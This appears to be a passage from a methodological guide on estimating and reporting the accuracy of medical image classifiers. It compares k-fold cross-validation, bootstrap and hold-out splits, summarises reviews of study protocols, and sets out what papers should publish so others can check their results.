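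Some of Collins and colleagues' advice doesn't carry over to image networks. They argue that splitting a small dataset wastes data, and that splitting a very large one is unnecessary because accuracy on the training data is already a good estimate of accuracy on new data. Their example is a logistic regression on 14 measurements, but a fine-tuned network can classify thousands of training images almost perfectly and still do worse on new ones.

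Their version of the bootstrap, like the .632 bootstrap, overstates the accuracy of a model that memorises its training data. It trains a model on cases drawn with replacement, then subtracts the model's accuracy on the full dataset from its accuracy on the drawn cases. It averages this difference over many draws and subtracts the average from the training accuracy. In Kohavi's example of random labels and two equally common classes, a model that memorises gets the 63.2% of cases in its draw right and half of the others, or 81.6% of the full dataset. The correction is therefore only 18.4 points, and the estimate is 81.6% instead of the true 50%. K-fold cross-validation would give about 50%, so it is safer for networks that memorise their training images.

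The scoring rules for radiomics, which makes predictions from measurements of medical images, seem to favor a fixed split over cross-validation. Under Item #26 of METRICS, a quality score for radiomics studies, a study gets credit for internal testing if it tests on held-out patients from the same source. In the examples given, a study that randomly split 293 patients into 205 for training and 88 for testing gets credit, but a hypothetical study that used 10-fold cross-validation on 450 patients does not. At 90% accuracy, though, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 3.2 percentage points with 88 test patients and 1.4 with 450.

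The rule is meant to prevent leakage, not noise. As described, the hypothetical study could have involved tuning on the test folds, but a study that uses nested cross-validation can receive the credit. Bradshaw, Huemann and colleagues, in *A Guide to Cross-Validation for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging* (2023), present cross-validation as a way to estimate prediction error and reduce some of the bias from tuning and choosing algorithms. In METRICS, it is mainly a tool for tuning. The two positions are compatible if researchers tune only within the training part of each split. This also meets Collins and colleagues' demand to use all the data.

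### How common each protocol is

Menezes and colleagues reviewed 278 Alzheimer's studies, most of which used brain images. About half of the 278 used k-fold cross-validation, with ten folds in 73 studies and five in 47. Another 80 studies (29%) used a single hold-out split, 37 used leave-one-out and 11 used nested cross-validation. About 4% tested on independent external data.

Single splits are becoming more common in this field. Between 2016–2017 and 2024–2025, the share of studies using k-fold cross-validation fell from 63.0% to 40.4%, while the share using a hold-out split rose from 18.5% to 44.7%. Menezes and colleagues suggest that training deep networks repeatedly takes too much computation. About 40% of the studies had fewer than 200 participants, so a single split often leaves a small test set. With 200 participants, a 20% test set has 40 people, and an accuracy of 94% has a standard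 error of 3.8 percentage points.

Median accuracy was 94.0% for both k-fold and hold-out studies but 84.0% for studies that used nested cross-validation. Lower tuning bias in the nested studies may explain part of that gap. But there were only 11 of them, and they may have worked on harder tasks, such as predicting who will develop the disease.

*Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Metastatic Gastrointestinal Cancer*, a 2025 review, found k-fold cross-validation in 16 of 46 articles, half with five folds and half with ten. One other article averaged results over 100 random splits. The review describes ten folds as more robust than five and random splits as possibly more variable. Neither claim is reliable as a general rule, since five and ten folds both test each image once, and 20 random splits gave less variable results than one round of five folds in Eve and colleagues' experiments.

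### What to publish with the accuracy

Baygin and colleagues point out that "10-fold cross-validation was used" is not an adequate description. Other researchers can reuse a result if the paper or its supplement contains:

- A list of the files in the training, validation and test parts of every split or round.
- The number of images and groups in each part, with class proportions. *CLEAR item#15*, from a reporting checklist by Kocak and colleagues, also asks whether the researchers split by patient, image or institution, and how the parts differ.
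- The score on every fold or split, so that readers can calculate the spread themselves and compare two methods fold by fold.
- A table of predictions with the image, its group, the round, the true class and the network's score for each class. Other researchers can then calculate a different measure, run McNemar's test or redraw whole patients for a confidence interval.
- The random seeds, the software versions and the number of settings tried.
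- The meaning of the plus-or-minus figure and how the researcher calculated it.

For the new method in the second example, a full statement might read: "Accuracy was 90.4% in stratified 5-fold cross-validation on 1,500 images of 1,500 objects. The fold spread was 1.6 points, and the 95% interval with the Nadeau-Bengio correction was 87.4% to 93.4%."

Reviewers can ask for these details. Under Kline and colleagues' scheme, reviewers score each of 35 items 0, 1 or 2, and one item covers how the data were split and the size of each part. A paper that omits this information loses only two of 70 points, but a zero on any item is generally a reason for major revision or rejection.

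### Reading a paper that leaves things out

Suppose a paper reports "94.2% ± 1.1%" from 10-fold cross-validation on 500 photographs of skin lesions, with no further details. Each fold has 50 images, so test-set noise alone should give a fold spread of about 3.3 points. A spread as small as 1.1 would occur by chance less than once in a thousand times. The 1.1 is therefore probably the standard error, which should be about 3.3/√10 = 1.0. If so, the fold spread is 1.1 × √10 = 3.5 points, and the corrected 95% interval is ± 3.6 points. The other possibility is that 1.1 is the fold spread, and that it is small because near-copies of the same lesions are spread over all the folds, making them unusually alike.

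If the paper doesn't mention patients, the reader should assume that the researchers split by image and treat 94.2% as a likely upper limit for new patients. The reader can't tell how much to subtract, because splitting by image has raised scores by between 0 and 30 points. If the paper compares 20 settings and mentions no validation images, the best score is probably inflated too. With 20 equally good settings that share half their errors, the inflation would be about 1.4 points.

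Readers can sometimes work out a missing test set size from the reported accuracies. Suppose a paper reports 95.83% for its own method and 93.75% for the runner-up on one fixed split. For test sets under 500 images, 95.83% is possible only if the size is a multiple of 24, and 93.75% only if it is a multiple of 16, so the size must be a multiple of 48. If the test set has 48 images, the methods classified 46 and 45 correctly, and a difference of one image accounts for the two-point lead.

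A missing file list is harder to work around. Unless the authors supply it, nobody else can test a new method on the same images, and the only fair comparisons are between methods the authors trained and tested themselves.
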